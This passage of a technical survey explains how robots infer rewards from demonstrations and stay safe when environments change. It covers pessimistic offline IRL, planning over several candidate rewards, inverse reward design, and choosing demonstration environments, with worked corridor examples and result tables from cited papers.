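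with A equal to zero for the expert's own actions. Under this reward, the expert's actions are worth V(s) and every other action is worth A less, so the expert is optimal. Different choices of V and A produce different feasible rewards.

The learner has to estimate which actions the expert takes and where each action leads, and both estimates can be wrong. The algorithm therefore subtracts a bonus b(s, a) that is, with high probability, at least as large as the combined error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bonus is roughly

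b = √(v/n) + H/n, but at most H

where n is the number of times the data contain the action in that state, v is the variance of V over the recorded next states, and H is the length of a trip. If H = 20 and v = 4, an action recorded 100 times loses 0.4, one recorded 4 times loses 6, and one never recorded loses 20. If the robot never entered X, the inferred reward of 4 for entering it falls to −16, and the planner takes the direct route.

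This bonus protects against sampling error but not against the ambiguity of IRL. Suppose the data also include trips by a robot that wandered through the building and entered X 10,000 times, with a note of what the operator would have done in each place. The bonus for entering X falls to about 0.02, so the reward for entering it rises to about 3.98. The recordings contain no rewards, and the operator's choices fit a value of −100 as well as they fit a value of 4. The planner therefore enters the stairwell after the builder installs the door.

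The algorithm's accuracy guarantee requires a lot of data for long tasks. With complete expert trips and rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the number of trips sufficient for the guarantee grows as H³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the length of the task and ε is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many trips, and doubling the length of the task takes eight times as many. Zhao and colleagues extend the result to new dynamics using coefficients that measure how similar the two environments are, and the required data also grow with those coefficients. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves experiments to later work.

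### Pessimistic dynamics instead of a penalty

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that is cautious without an explicit penalty. Most offline methods learn the dynamics first and then infer the reward. This one infers both together, assuming that an expert's choices reveal both what the expert believes about the environment and what the expert wants.

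The method is Bayesian and starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each combination of reward and dynamics before the expert's choices are considered. The prior favours dynamics that predict the recorded next states well, and a number λ sets how strongly it does so. A large λ amounts to assuming that the expert understands the environment accurately. The learner then looks for the most probable combination given the data.

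When λ is large, the quantity to maximize is approximately

(inferred return of the expert's recorded trips) − (value of the learner's policy in the learned dynamics)

The learned dynamics affect only the second term, so training makes them as unfavourable to the learner's policy as possible. The prior keeps them accurate where data exist, so they become pessimistic only elsewhere. For example, if no recorded robot went through a gate, the learned model may predict that the gate leads somewhere bad, and the planner then avoids it whatever reward lies behind it.

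In a 5 by 5 grid, Wei and colleagues compared values of λ using 100 expert trips from one corner to the opposite corner. With λ at 0.5 or 10, the inferred reward was high only near the true goal. With λ at 0.001, it was also high much further away, and the learned model allowed diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, that the grid forbids. The method had attributed part of the expert's success to dynamics that made the goal easier to reach than it really was.

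Wei and colleagues then tested two versions of the method on three simulated robots, using ten expert demonstrations and three kinds of additional data. Their algorithms outperformed the others, including CLARE, in six of the nine settings. They had expected to beat CLARE because CLARE needs more expert data to work well. Their method clearly lost on the HalfCheetah robot when the additional data covered the expert's behaviour poorly, and they suspect that the pessimistic dynamics were too conservative in that setting.

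An engineer who takes only the reward to a new building loses much of this protection, because the caution is in the dynamics model. A planner with an accurate map of where the new door leads no longer uses the pessimistic guess. The method then does nothing to stop an inferred value of 4 for X from sending the robot through the door.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A pessimistic planner can also do well with a reward that is completely wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained a hopping robot from fixed data sets after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. The resulting policies often did much better than both the policy that collected the data and a clone of it, and some outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

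The explanation has two parts. The first is that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem:

maximize the return under the given reward, without leaving the support of the data

The constraint applies to the whole future, not just the next action. A policy trained by behavioral cloning can take a familiar action that leads to an unfamiliar state two steps later, whereas a pessimistic planner accounts for that later state when choosing the action.

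The second part is a bias in how people collect data. Li, Misra and colleagues illustrate it with a grid that contains lava and a key, which is the goal. The recording stops early whenever the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there, so long recordings tend to end near the key. The planner assigns the lowest possible return to anything beyond the end of a recording, which favours behaviour that the data cover for a long time. The planner found the same good policy with all three wrong rewards, while the clone failed.

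They call a pessimistic algorithm "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data favour good behaviour. The theorem also requires the data to cover what the best policy does. A wider data set lets more policies satisfy the constraint, which makes a better policy available when the reward is correct but also gives a wrong reward more influence over which policy is chosen.

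So a high score from a pessimistic planner is weak evidence that the inferred reward is accurate. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control, to measure how much of the performance comes from the data. Yue and colleagues do not report such a control for CLARE. But their naive method scored poorly, which shows that adding an offline algorithm to IRL was not enough to succeed on those small data sets.

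The bias can also cause problems for the engineer. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour if staying within the data conflicts with what the user wants. This can happen if the building has changed and the recordings cover a route that has since become dangerous.

### When the best route is new

A conservative reward makes every unfamiliar route less attractive, including safe ones. Suppose the engineer subtracts k for each unfamiliar cell the robot enters, and that in the three changed versions of the corridor, only the last cell of each alternative route is familiar. The route through X then has five unfamiliar cells, and the safe 8-step route has seven. A stairwell on the direct route counts as one unfamiliar cell.

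| Change to the building | Inferred returns after the penalty | Values of k that select the best route |
|---|---|---|
| New door to X | 6 direct, 8 − 5k through X | Above 0.4 |
| Stairwell on the direct route, X sealed off | 1 − k direct, 2 − 7k by the safe route | Below 0.17 |
| Direct route closed, door to X open | 8 − 5k through X, 2 − 7k by the safe route, −20 for waiting | None |

No value of k works in both of the first two buildings, which was also true of the KL penalty. In the third, a larger k makes the safe route look even worse compared with X, because the safe route has more unfamiliar cells. Once k exceeds 5.6, the robot waits at the barrier.

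A penalty based on disagreement can do better. If the five models agree that ordinary floor is harmless but give X a value of 0 with a standard deviation of 4.1, the route through X is worth −0.1 in the third building, while the safe route keeps its value of 2, so the robot takes the safe route. This works only if the reward treats new floor as the same kind of surface as the old floor. If the reward depends only on position, both routes are equally unfamiliar.

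*When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies a practical case in which this caution limits a robot. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may be able to move it along only one axis at a time, although the arm can move along several at once. The demonstrations reach the right goal, but slowly, and the shortest path goes through states the person never visited.

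The cautious baseline in their study infers a measure of progress, f(s). The target is δᵈ, with δ below 1, for a demonstrated state d steps from the goal, and zero for every state in the robot's own trips. The reward for a step is the increase in f. With δ = 0.95, a demonstrated state 12 steps from the goal has a value of 0.54. A robot that leaves the path there for a new state gets a reward of about −0.54, as though it had lost all its progress. It recovers this only by returning to high-value states, so it has little incentive to try shortcuts.

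The remedy, LfCD-GRIP, fills in the missing values from the robot's own trips. It runs the network for f several times with random parts switched off and treats a state as reliable if the outputs vary no more than they do on demonstrated states. When a trip passes through two reliable states, the method interpolates the number of steps to the goal for the states between them. Suppose a robot leaves the demonstrated path 12 steps from the goal and, after five steps, rejoins it 2 steps from the goal. The four states in between count as 10, 8, 6 and 4 steps away, so f rises steadily from 0.54 to 0.90 over the detour. States that don't lie between two reliable ones keep a target of zero. Early in training, the method also sets most interpolated targets to zero, then gradually relaxes this.

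Only LfCD-GRIP found the diagonal shortcut in a grid where the robot could move diagonally but the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically. In a maze, it needed 100 steps on average, compared with 113 for the cautious baseline. On a physical WidowX arm, it completed a picking task in 12 seconds, while a cloned policy took 100 seconds. Li, Jain and colleagues call this ten times faster, but it was about eight times faster.

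The maze result suggests that the cautious reward did not always reduce performance much. The comparison on the physical arm was with cloning, so it does not isolate the effect of caution on performance. In simulation, the cautious baseline failed to learn the picking task at all.

Interpolation also removes some of the protection of low rewards. In the third building, the routes through X and the safe cells both start and end on the old path. If the robot passes through X and continues to the goal, the method gives X a share of the progress, even though the true reward there is −100. If a fall ends the trip, the robot never reaches a second reliable state, and the value stays low. The method therefore suits tasks in which any route to the goal is acceptable and the robot can safely try new routes during training.

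Other recent work draws on sources besides the demonstrations for information about unfamiliar states. Li, Jain and colleagues mention ReWiND (2025) and Robometer (2026), which use large robotics data sets, pretrained vision-language models or both to estimate progress. Such a model might recognize a stairwell that appears in none of the demonstrations, but, as with GIFT, a planner could exploit its mistakes.

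### When ending the trip becomes attractive

Lowering rewards can also change how long the robot keeps going. If every trip has the same length, subtracting a constant from the reward at each step lowers all returns equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the robot can end a trip early, it can avoid some of the subtractions.

Suppose a dock beside the starting point ends the trip in one step, for a return of −1. The direct route takes four steps and has a return of 6. After the subtraction, delivery returns 6 − 4c and docking returns −1 − c, so the robot docks if c is above 2.33. With c = 3, delivery returns −6 and docking returns −4, so the robot docks even though the inferred reward still gives 10 for delivery. Docking is harmless, but a walking robot might end its trip by falling over.

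One correction is to treat the end of a trip as a state in which the robot stays until the time limit, and to subtract c for each step spent there as well. With a limit of 20 steps, every trip then loses 20c, and delivery is again better than docking.

The hopping experiment by Li, Misra and colleagues shows that pessimism about what follows the end of a recording can make a policy avoid ending its trip. A fall ends the hopper's trip, so with negated rewards an ordinary planner would have a reason to fall quickly. The pessimistic policies instead stayed upright longer than the policy that collected the data. This worked because the recordings of good hopping were long. If an engineer stops each recording as soon as the robot delivers its parcel, and the learner gives the lowest value to whatever follows, the learner will treat delivery as something to avoid. To prevent this, the engineer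 needs to record which trips ended in success and give that ending its own value.

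## Planning for several possible rewards and choosing demonstrations that narrow them

A conservative reward represents the engineer's uncertainty as a single lowered value for each state. A planner can instead keep several candidate rewards that all fit the demonstrations, calculate how well each plan would do under each candidate, and use the results to choose a plan. The engineer can also ask for new demonstrations that rule out some of the candidates.

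### Average, worst-case and risk-weighted rules

Suppose builders put two new doors in the corridor, one to cell X and one to cell Y. Passing through either cell used to take 6 extra steps and now takes 2. Three candidate rewards, A, B and C, fit the old demonstrations, and the engineer considers them equally likely. Each gives 10 for reaching the goal and −1 per step. A also gives 4 for X and 3 for Y, B gives 5 for X and 3 for Y, and C gives −1 for X and 1.5 for Y.

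| Route | Return under A | Under B | Under C | Average | Average of the two lowest | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Through Y | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Through X | 8 | 9 | 3 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |

A planner that maximizes the average return goes through X, while one that maximizes the lowest return takes the direct route. A risk-weighted rule lies between these two and averages over only the worst cases, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. If the engineer counts the worst two thirds of the cases, the robot goes through Y. Counting all the cases gives the average rule, and counting only the worst third gives the worst-case rule.

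The average rule protects the robot from a disaster only if the engineer considers the disaster likely enough. Suppose reward C assigns X −100 instead of −1. With equal probabilities, the average return through X falls to −26 and the robot goes through Y. But if the engineer gives C a probability below 1.5 per cent and splits the rest between A and B, the robot goes through X again. As long as C is among the candidates, the worst-case rule keeps the robot on the direct route, however small C's probability.

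Another weakness of the worst-case rule is that its choice depends on what the planner measures returns against, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*. Rewards have no natural zero, so the planner has to choose a reference. If it subtracts the return of the route through Y under each reward, that route scores 0 under all three. The direct route's lowest score is then −1, under A and B, and the lowest score for the route through X is −2.5, under C, so the rule chooses Y. If the planner measures against the route through X instead, the rule chooses X. The rule chooses the reference route unless another route has a higher return under every candidate reward.

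Regret compares each route with the best one under the same reward, which avoids an arbitrary reference. In the table, the route through Y has the smallest worst-case regret. Another possible reference is the demonstrator's return. The min-max version of IRL, which Villin and colleagues credit to Syed and Schapire (2007), measures a policy's return against the demonstrator's under the reward least favourable to the policy. In a new building, however, nobody knows what the demonstrator's return would be.

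### What the average reward looks like

A policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, so its average return under several rewards equals its return under the average reward. In the example, the average value of X is 2.7, and a planner that uses only this value also computes an expected return of 6.7 for the route through X. The average rule is therefore ordinary planning with the average reward. It remains to find that reward when the candidates are all the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

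In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) answer this for three models of the demonstrator. They first had to decide how to weight the candidate rewards, because the feasible set contains rewards of unlimited size and has no average until the engineer limits it. An established Bayesian method gives equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this equal weighting can still make some policies more likely than others before the demonstrator has done anything.

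For example, suppose a robot can go left to a single parking space, or right to a junction with a near space and a far space. The value of each space is a random number between −1 and 1, so each is the best of the three a third of the time. A complete policy also specifies what the robot would do at the junction if it got there. The policy "go right, then take the near space" is best a third of the time, while "go left, but take the near space if at the junction" is best only a sixth of the time.

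Their alternative limits the two ingredients of a feasible reward, rather than the reward itself. As in the pessimistic algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, these are a value V(s) for each state and a loss A(s, a) for each action that is not the best. V ranges evenly around zero, so its contribution averages out. The loss is zero for the demonstrated action and, on average, half its maximum for every other action. In a state the demonstrator never visits, any action could be the best one with equal probability. After rescaling, the average reward, or centroid, for an optimal demonstrator is

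- 1 for the demonstrated action in a visited state,
- 0 for any other action in a visited state, and
- 1 divided by the number of actions, for every action in an unvisited state.

This is almost the reward that SQIL uses, and it ranks the actions in visited states exactly as the reward that merely restates the demonstrator's policy does. In the corridor, following the old route and then parking at the goal earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so the robot correctly ignores the new door to X. But it also drives into a new stairwell on the direct route, and when builders close that route, it pushes against the barrier and earns 1 per step. A clone does the same in all three buildings. Averaging over all the rewards that the demonstrations allow therefore produces behavior close to copying.

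The maximum-entropy model gives a similar result. Its centroid is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. With this reward, IRL is equivalent to cloning when the planner has an entropy bonus. Lazzati and Metelli's planner doesn't have one, so it may also steer toward states in which the demonstrator was especially predictable.

Their method still improves on a clone by giving a robot that leaves the demonstrated path a reason to return to it, and by letting the planner obey added constraints, such as a list of forbidden cells. The centroid is also easy to calculate, whereas minimizing the worst-case regret over the feasible set is computationally hard in general. If an optimal demonstrator's route has ten states and each occurs on at least 5 per cent of trips, 106 trips are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95 per cent confidence.

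Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on a 10-by-10 grid where the new environment reverses the controls, so that the command "right" moves the agent left. The resulting policies resembled policies that match the demonstrator's old occupancy as closely as the new environment allows. The main difference was that the centroid treats all visited states equally, however often the demonstrator visited them. These comparisons show how the average rule behaves, but they don't measure regret under a true reward. Villin and colleagues list another paper by Lazzati and Metelli, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2026), among recent work on finding rewards that are robust to this ambiguity.

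### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the worst-case rule to keep the robot in Lavaland off the lava that its designer forgot to penalize. They treat the reward the designer wrote, rather than a demonstration, as evidence about the true reward.

They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the training map. Let φ̃ be the feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces there, and let w be a candidate for the true weights. Then

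P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward, and β represents the designer's skill. Z(w) corrects for candidates under which any behaviour would look good. The training map has no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero and the lava weight has no effect on the exponent. The distribution for that weight therefore stays as wide as it was at the start. The weights for dirt and grass do affect the exponent, so the robot becomes more certain about them.

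The robot then samples candidate rewards and plans for the worst one, chosen either for the whole trip or separately at each step. Suppose a trip crosses one square of gravel and one of sand. One sampled reward gives 3 for gravel and −2 for sand, and the other gives −2 for gravel and 3 for sand. Each reward totals 1 over the whole trip, so the worst total is 1. Taking the worst reward at each step gives −2 twice, for a total of −4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version much more reliable. The step-by-step version needs only one sample with a low value for lava, whereas the whole-trip version needs a single sample that has the worst value for every terrain.

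The planner also needs a reference. Of the three tried, the behaviour from the training map worked best, probably because the training and test maps were so similar. With this reference, an unsure robot tries to collect the same features as it did in training, which resembles a support constraint.

Lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps, and the researchers counted how often the robot touched it. They ran the test under increasingly difficult conditions:

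- The robot had a separate indicator for lava, which was always off during training.
- Two sensors agreed about every training square, but on the test map lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- The robot had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements per square, and the designer fitted the reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- A classifier that knew only those three terrains processed the measurements before the reward was applied.

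With indicators, the risk-averse robot avoided lava far more reliably than the literal one, and the pattern was similar with raw measurements. With two sensors, the risk-averse robot went to the target both sensors agreed on. The classifier made the task much harder for every method because it sometimes labelled a lava square as the target, and the planner can't be cautious about unfamiliar terrain when the classifier labels it as familiar.

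In one version of the method, the robot runs maximum-entropy IRL as if it had seen β demonstrations with the feature totals φ̃. The same reasoning should therefore apply to real demonstrations, though the study did not include any. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that such a robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would steer around an unexpected pot of gold, for example, and they suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases.

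### A robot that had never driven through mud

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to demonstrations. A person drove a simulated ground robot around part of a village, almost entirely on asphalt, with a little on grass. The test routes also included mud, which was absent from that part of the village.

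The learner considers 64 candidate rewards, which give each of the three terrains a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. It uses the maximum-entropy model to calculate each candidate's probability given the demonstrations. For each terrain, it measures how evenly the probability is spread over the four weights, on a scale from 0 for certainty to 1 for complete ignorance. If this measure is at least 0.99, the terrain gets the lowest weight, −2; otherwise it gets the average weight.

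They compared two versions of this learner with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. One version starts with nearly equal probabilities for all candidates, and the other starts with the engineer's own preferences among the terrains. The table gives the weights and the average share of the route that the robot spent in mud, over five runs:

| Learner | Grass | Mud | Asphalt | Mud in test 1 | Mud in test 2 | Mud in test 3 |
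|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal starting probabilities | −0.26 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Engineer's preferences | −0.69 | −1.25 | 1.00 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 31% | 17% | 90% |

Maximum-entropy IRL left mud at its initial weight of zero, as it had the flower beds on the second campus, and so ranked mud above grass. Both Bayesian learners avoided mud completely in two of the three tests. In test 2, avoiding it made the route more than 430 units long instead of 267. Route lengths were similar in the other two tests.

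The method's cautious rule never applied to mud, although the title calls the method risk-averse. The uncertainty about mud was 0.98 for the learner with equal starting probabilities and 0.80 for the learner with the engineer's preferences. Both values were below the threshold of 0.99, so both learners used the average weight, and the experiment tests the average rule. With a threshold of 0.95, the learner with equal starting probabilities would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

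The average rule worked here because the demonstrations left almost no doubt that asphalt deserved the highest weight, 1, while an unseen terrain gets an average over the whole range, which must be lower. The same rule would give an unseen terrain a higher weight than a familiar one at the bottom of the range. The test also depended on the simulator's own labels for asphalt, grass and mud, so the robot could always tell when a terrain was new.

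### Demonstrations in a second environment

Planning for several rewards limits the harm from ambiguity but doesn't rule out any candidates, which demonstrations in a different environment can do. The trips in the old corridor show only that X is worth less than 6, the return lost by taking the detour. Suppose the operator now drives the same robot with the door to X open and still takes the direct route. That route has a return of 6, while the route through X has a return of 4 plus the value of X, so X can be worth at most 2. This rules out the inferred value of 4, and under every remaining candidate the route through X has no higher return than the direct route.

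If builders also close the direct route and the operator takes the safe route, which has a return of 2, X can be worth at most −2. No trip shows that X's true value is −100, but the robot doesn't need to know that to avoid the stairwell. More trips in the old corridor would have left the upper limit on X at 6.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies this approach. According to Villin and colleagues, the paper shows that a learner that chooses the tasks can identify the expert's reward if it sees the expert's full policy in each one. The paper also bounds the number of mistakes the learner makes if an adversary chooses the tasks.

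For a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model, theory gives an exact condition for when two environments are enough. If the learner knows the full policy in one environment, the only remaining freedom in the reward is potential shaping. A second environment gives the learner another set of permitted shaping terms, and a wrong reward survives only if it differs from the true one by a term that belongs to both sets. A constant added to every reward always belongs to both, and it is harmless when all trips have the same length. Rolland and colleagues (2022) showed that nothing else survives exactly when

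rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states, and P₀ and P₁ hold the probability of each next state for every state-action pair in the two environments. E marks which state each pair belongs to. Each column describes how the rewards change when one state's potential increases by 1. There are 2|S| columns, and the constant always makes one of them redundant, so the highest possible rank is 2|S| − 1.

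In the yard and shed example, the door always works in one environment and sometimes sticks in the other when the robot tries to enter the shed. The matrix has four columns, and its rank is 3 whenever the chance of sticking is above zero. Under this rank condition, a door that sticks one time in 1,000 identifies the reward as well as one that never opens.

### How different the environments should be

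*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this is true only if the learner knows the demonstrators' policies perfectly. Its counterexample has two states, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The agent's actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment and a tiny effect in the second. The rank condition holds, but the reward with its sign reversed fits both demonstrators almost perfectly, because neither had much influence over the outcome. In a third environment, the agent can either stay in the better state or leave, in which case it always returns on the next step. An agent that optimizes the reversed reward there loses about 4.8 of the 10 it would get by staying in the better state forever.

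They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The shaping terms that an environment permits form a flat surface through the origin, like a plane in ordinary space but with more dimensions. Principal angles describe how far two such surfaces tilt away from each other, from the smallest angle to the largest. The smallest is always zero, because both surfaces contain the constant. The second smallest, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and its size shows how clearly the demonstrations separate the true reward from the others. If both demonstrators fall short of optimal by at most ε under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

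ε / [c × sin²(θ₂/2)]

where c depends on constants such as the demonstrator's randomness and the discount factor. For the yard and the shed, with a discount factor of 0.9, the angles are

| How often the second door sticks | θ₂ | 1 / sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.02° | 36 million |
| 1 time in 5 | 4.2° | 730 |
| Always | 32° | 13 |

A small error in the fit can have enormous consequences if the engineer relies on the door that rarely sticks. The locked door is by far the most useful, even though it keeps the robot out of the shed, because it shows the learner what the operator does when the shed is out of reach. The learner can then separate the reward for each action from the value of the place that action used to lead to.

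A second theorem shows that a reward inferred from demonstrations in a single environment transfers with a small loss if the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that even very similar dynamics give no guarantee, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the reward and their agent continues to randomize its actions. The limit rules out the huge shaping terms that cause large losses after a tiny change in the dynamics.

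The constants make both guarantees too loose to predict a loss, so the theorems are more useful for comparing environments. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the planning horizon and shrinks as the demonstrator becomes more random. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards up to 1 and an entropy weight of 1, that factor alone is about 500 million.

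Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the comparison on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. They inferred a reward from both experts' demonstrations and tested it with a south wind, and also with no wind but rearranged controls. Stronger winds increased θ₂, and the rewards transferred better in both tests. The data sets ranged from 1,000 demonstrations per expert to a million, which is far more than most people could record with a real robot.

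### Choosing where to demonstrate next

Villin and colleagues reduce the number of demonstrations by letting the learner choose the environment for each one. This suits a laboratory where changing an object's friction or moving a wall is easy but an operator's time is scarce. In each round, the learner picks from a fixed list of possible dynamics, the expert demonstrates under those dynamics, and the learner updates its estimate of the reward weights.

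The choice depends on how much each environment would reveal. Let v be a direction in which the weights could be wrong, such as too small a penalty for stairs. For each environment P, the learner calculates a matrix H_P such that v · H_P v measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in P depends on an error in that direction. If the expert would act the same either way, the result is zero. The sum of these matrices over the demonstrations so far is H_k, which measures what the learner already knows. The information gain of an environment is

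g(P) = max over v of (v · H_P v) / (v · H_k v)

and the learner picks the environment with the largest gain. Suppose it has 40 units of information about the lawn penalty and 2 about the stairs penalty. A demonstration on the campus would add 5 units about the lawn and 0.1 about stairs, for ratios of 0.125 and 0.05. A demonstration in an office building would add 1 unit about each, for ratios of 0.025 and 0.5. The learner picks the office building, although the campus offers more information in total.

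This rule works because, as Villin and colleagues prove, the regret in each listed environment is at most that environment's gain times a factor that is the same for all of them. A demonstration in the environment with the largest gain therefore lowers the highest of these limits.

H_P depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so the proposed method starts with a warm-up in which the expert demonstrates in every environment in turn. The learner switches to the selection rule once its estimate of the weights is good enough. After that, the bound on regret is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. Apart from the warm-up, the bound depends on the number of independent directions in which the listed environments can provide information about the weights, not on the number of environments. With 100 environments and 10 such directions, it is about a tenth of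 the bound for taking the environments in turn throughout.

In an environment that is not on the list, the loss has the two parts that appeared earlier, and the full result shows what each depends on:

regret = O(d d_U / N) + O(g⊥(P) × B²)

The formula leaves out logarithms. N is the number of demonstrated trips, d_U is the number of directions the list can reveal, and d measures how noisy the expert's trips are. B is the limit on the size of the weights, and g⊥(P) measures how much behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. Better selection makes the first part shrink faster but doesn't affect the second, which the engineer can reduce only by adding a different kind of environment to the list. If the expert's choices reflect the true reward imperfectly, there is a further error that more trips don't remove.

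### The test on 1,000 unseen dynamics

In the main experiment, each problem had 20 states, 5 actions and 10 training environments with deterministic dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 new environments with random dynamics. In one type of training set, all pairs of environments were meant to differ by a similar amount. In the other, which they call arbitrarily diverse, some environments resembled each other and some stood apart. The table gives the largest regret over the 1,000 tests, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs:

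| Method | Demonstrations from | Evenly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | chosen environments | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | chosen environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, environments in turn | all environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
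| GAIL | one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Cloning | one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME, a robust imitation method | several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With demonstrations from one environment, cloning did better than both methods that infer a reward and replan with it. Even when IRL received demonstrations from each environment in turn, it barely beat cloning on the arbitrarily diverse set, where active selection had about a third less regret than cloning. The advantage of inferring a reward depended on where the demonstrations came from. GAIL did especially badly, which fits the earlier finding that a reward made to train one policy may work poorly for training a new one.

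The comparison with cloning is not quite fair, because the clone was trained in only one environment and used the same policy in all 1,000 tests. RIME, an imitation method trained on more varied environments, came close to the IRL methods on the evenly diverse set but did worse than the plain clone on the other set. The evenly diverse sets may have been less diverse than intended. The search used to build them had a target of 0.79 radians for the second principal angle, but the appendix lists an average of 0.03.

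The version without a warm-up scored best, but the main guarantee does not cover it. In a separate test over the training environments, a warm-up that used a third of the demonstrations increased the regret by about 15 per cent. Villin and colleagues suggest that the selection rule may not need a warm-up in practice because it already starts with directions for which it has no information.

They also tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and up to three reachable goals. Without a warm-up, active selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows the learner that no reachable cell is better than another. An unsolvable maze can therefore correct an inferred reward that is too high in some cells, as the locked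 door did for the shed. Choosing all the mazes in advance, without looking at any demonstrations, did worse than taking them in turn.

All these problems are small enough to list every state in a table, and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last layer of a neural network to supply the features, but they have not tested this. The learner must also know the dynamics of every environment on the list and compute a new policy for each one as its estimate of the reward changes. The theory assumes that the expert randomizes in the way the maximum-entropy model describes, so it does not cover a perfectly consistent expert.
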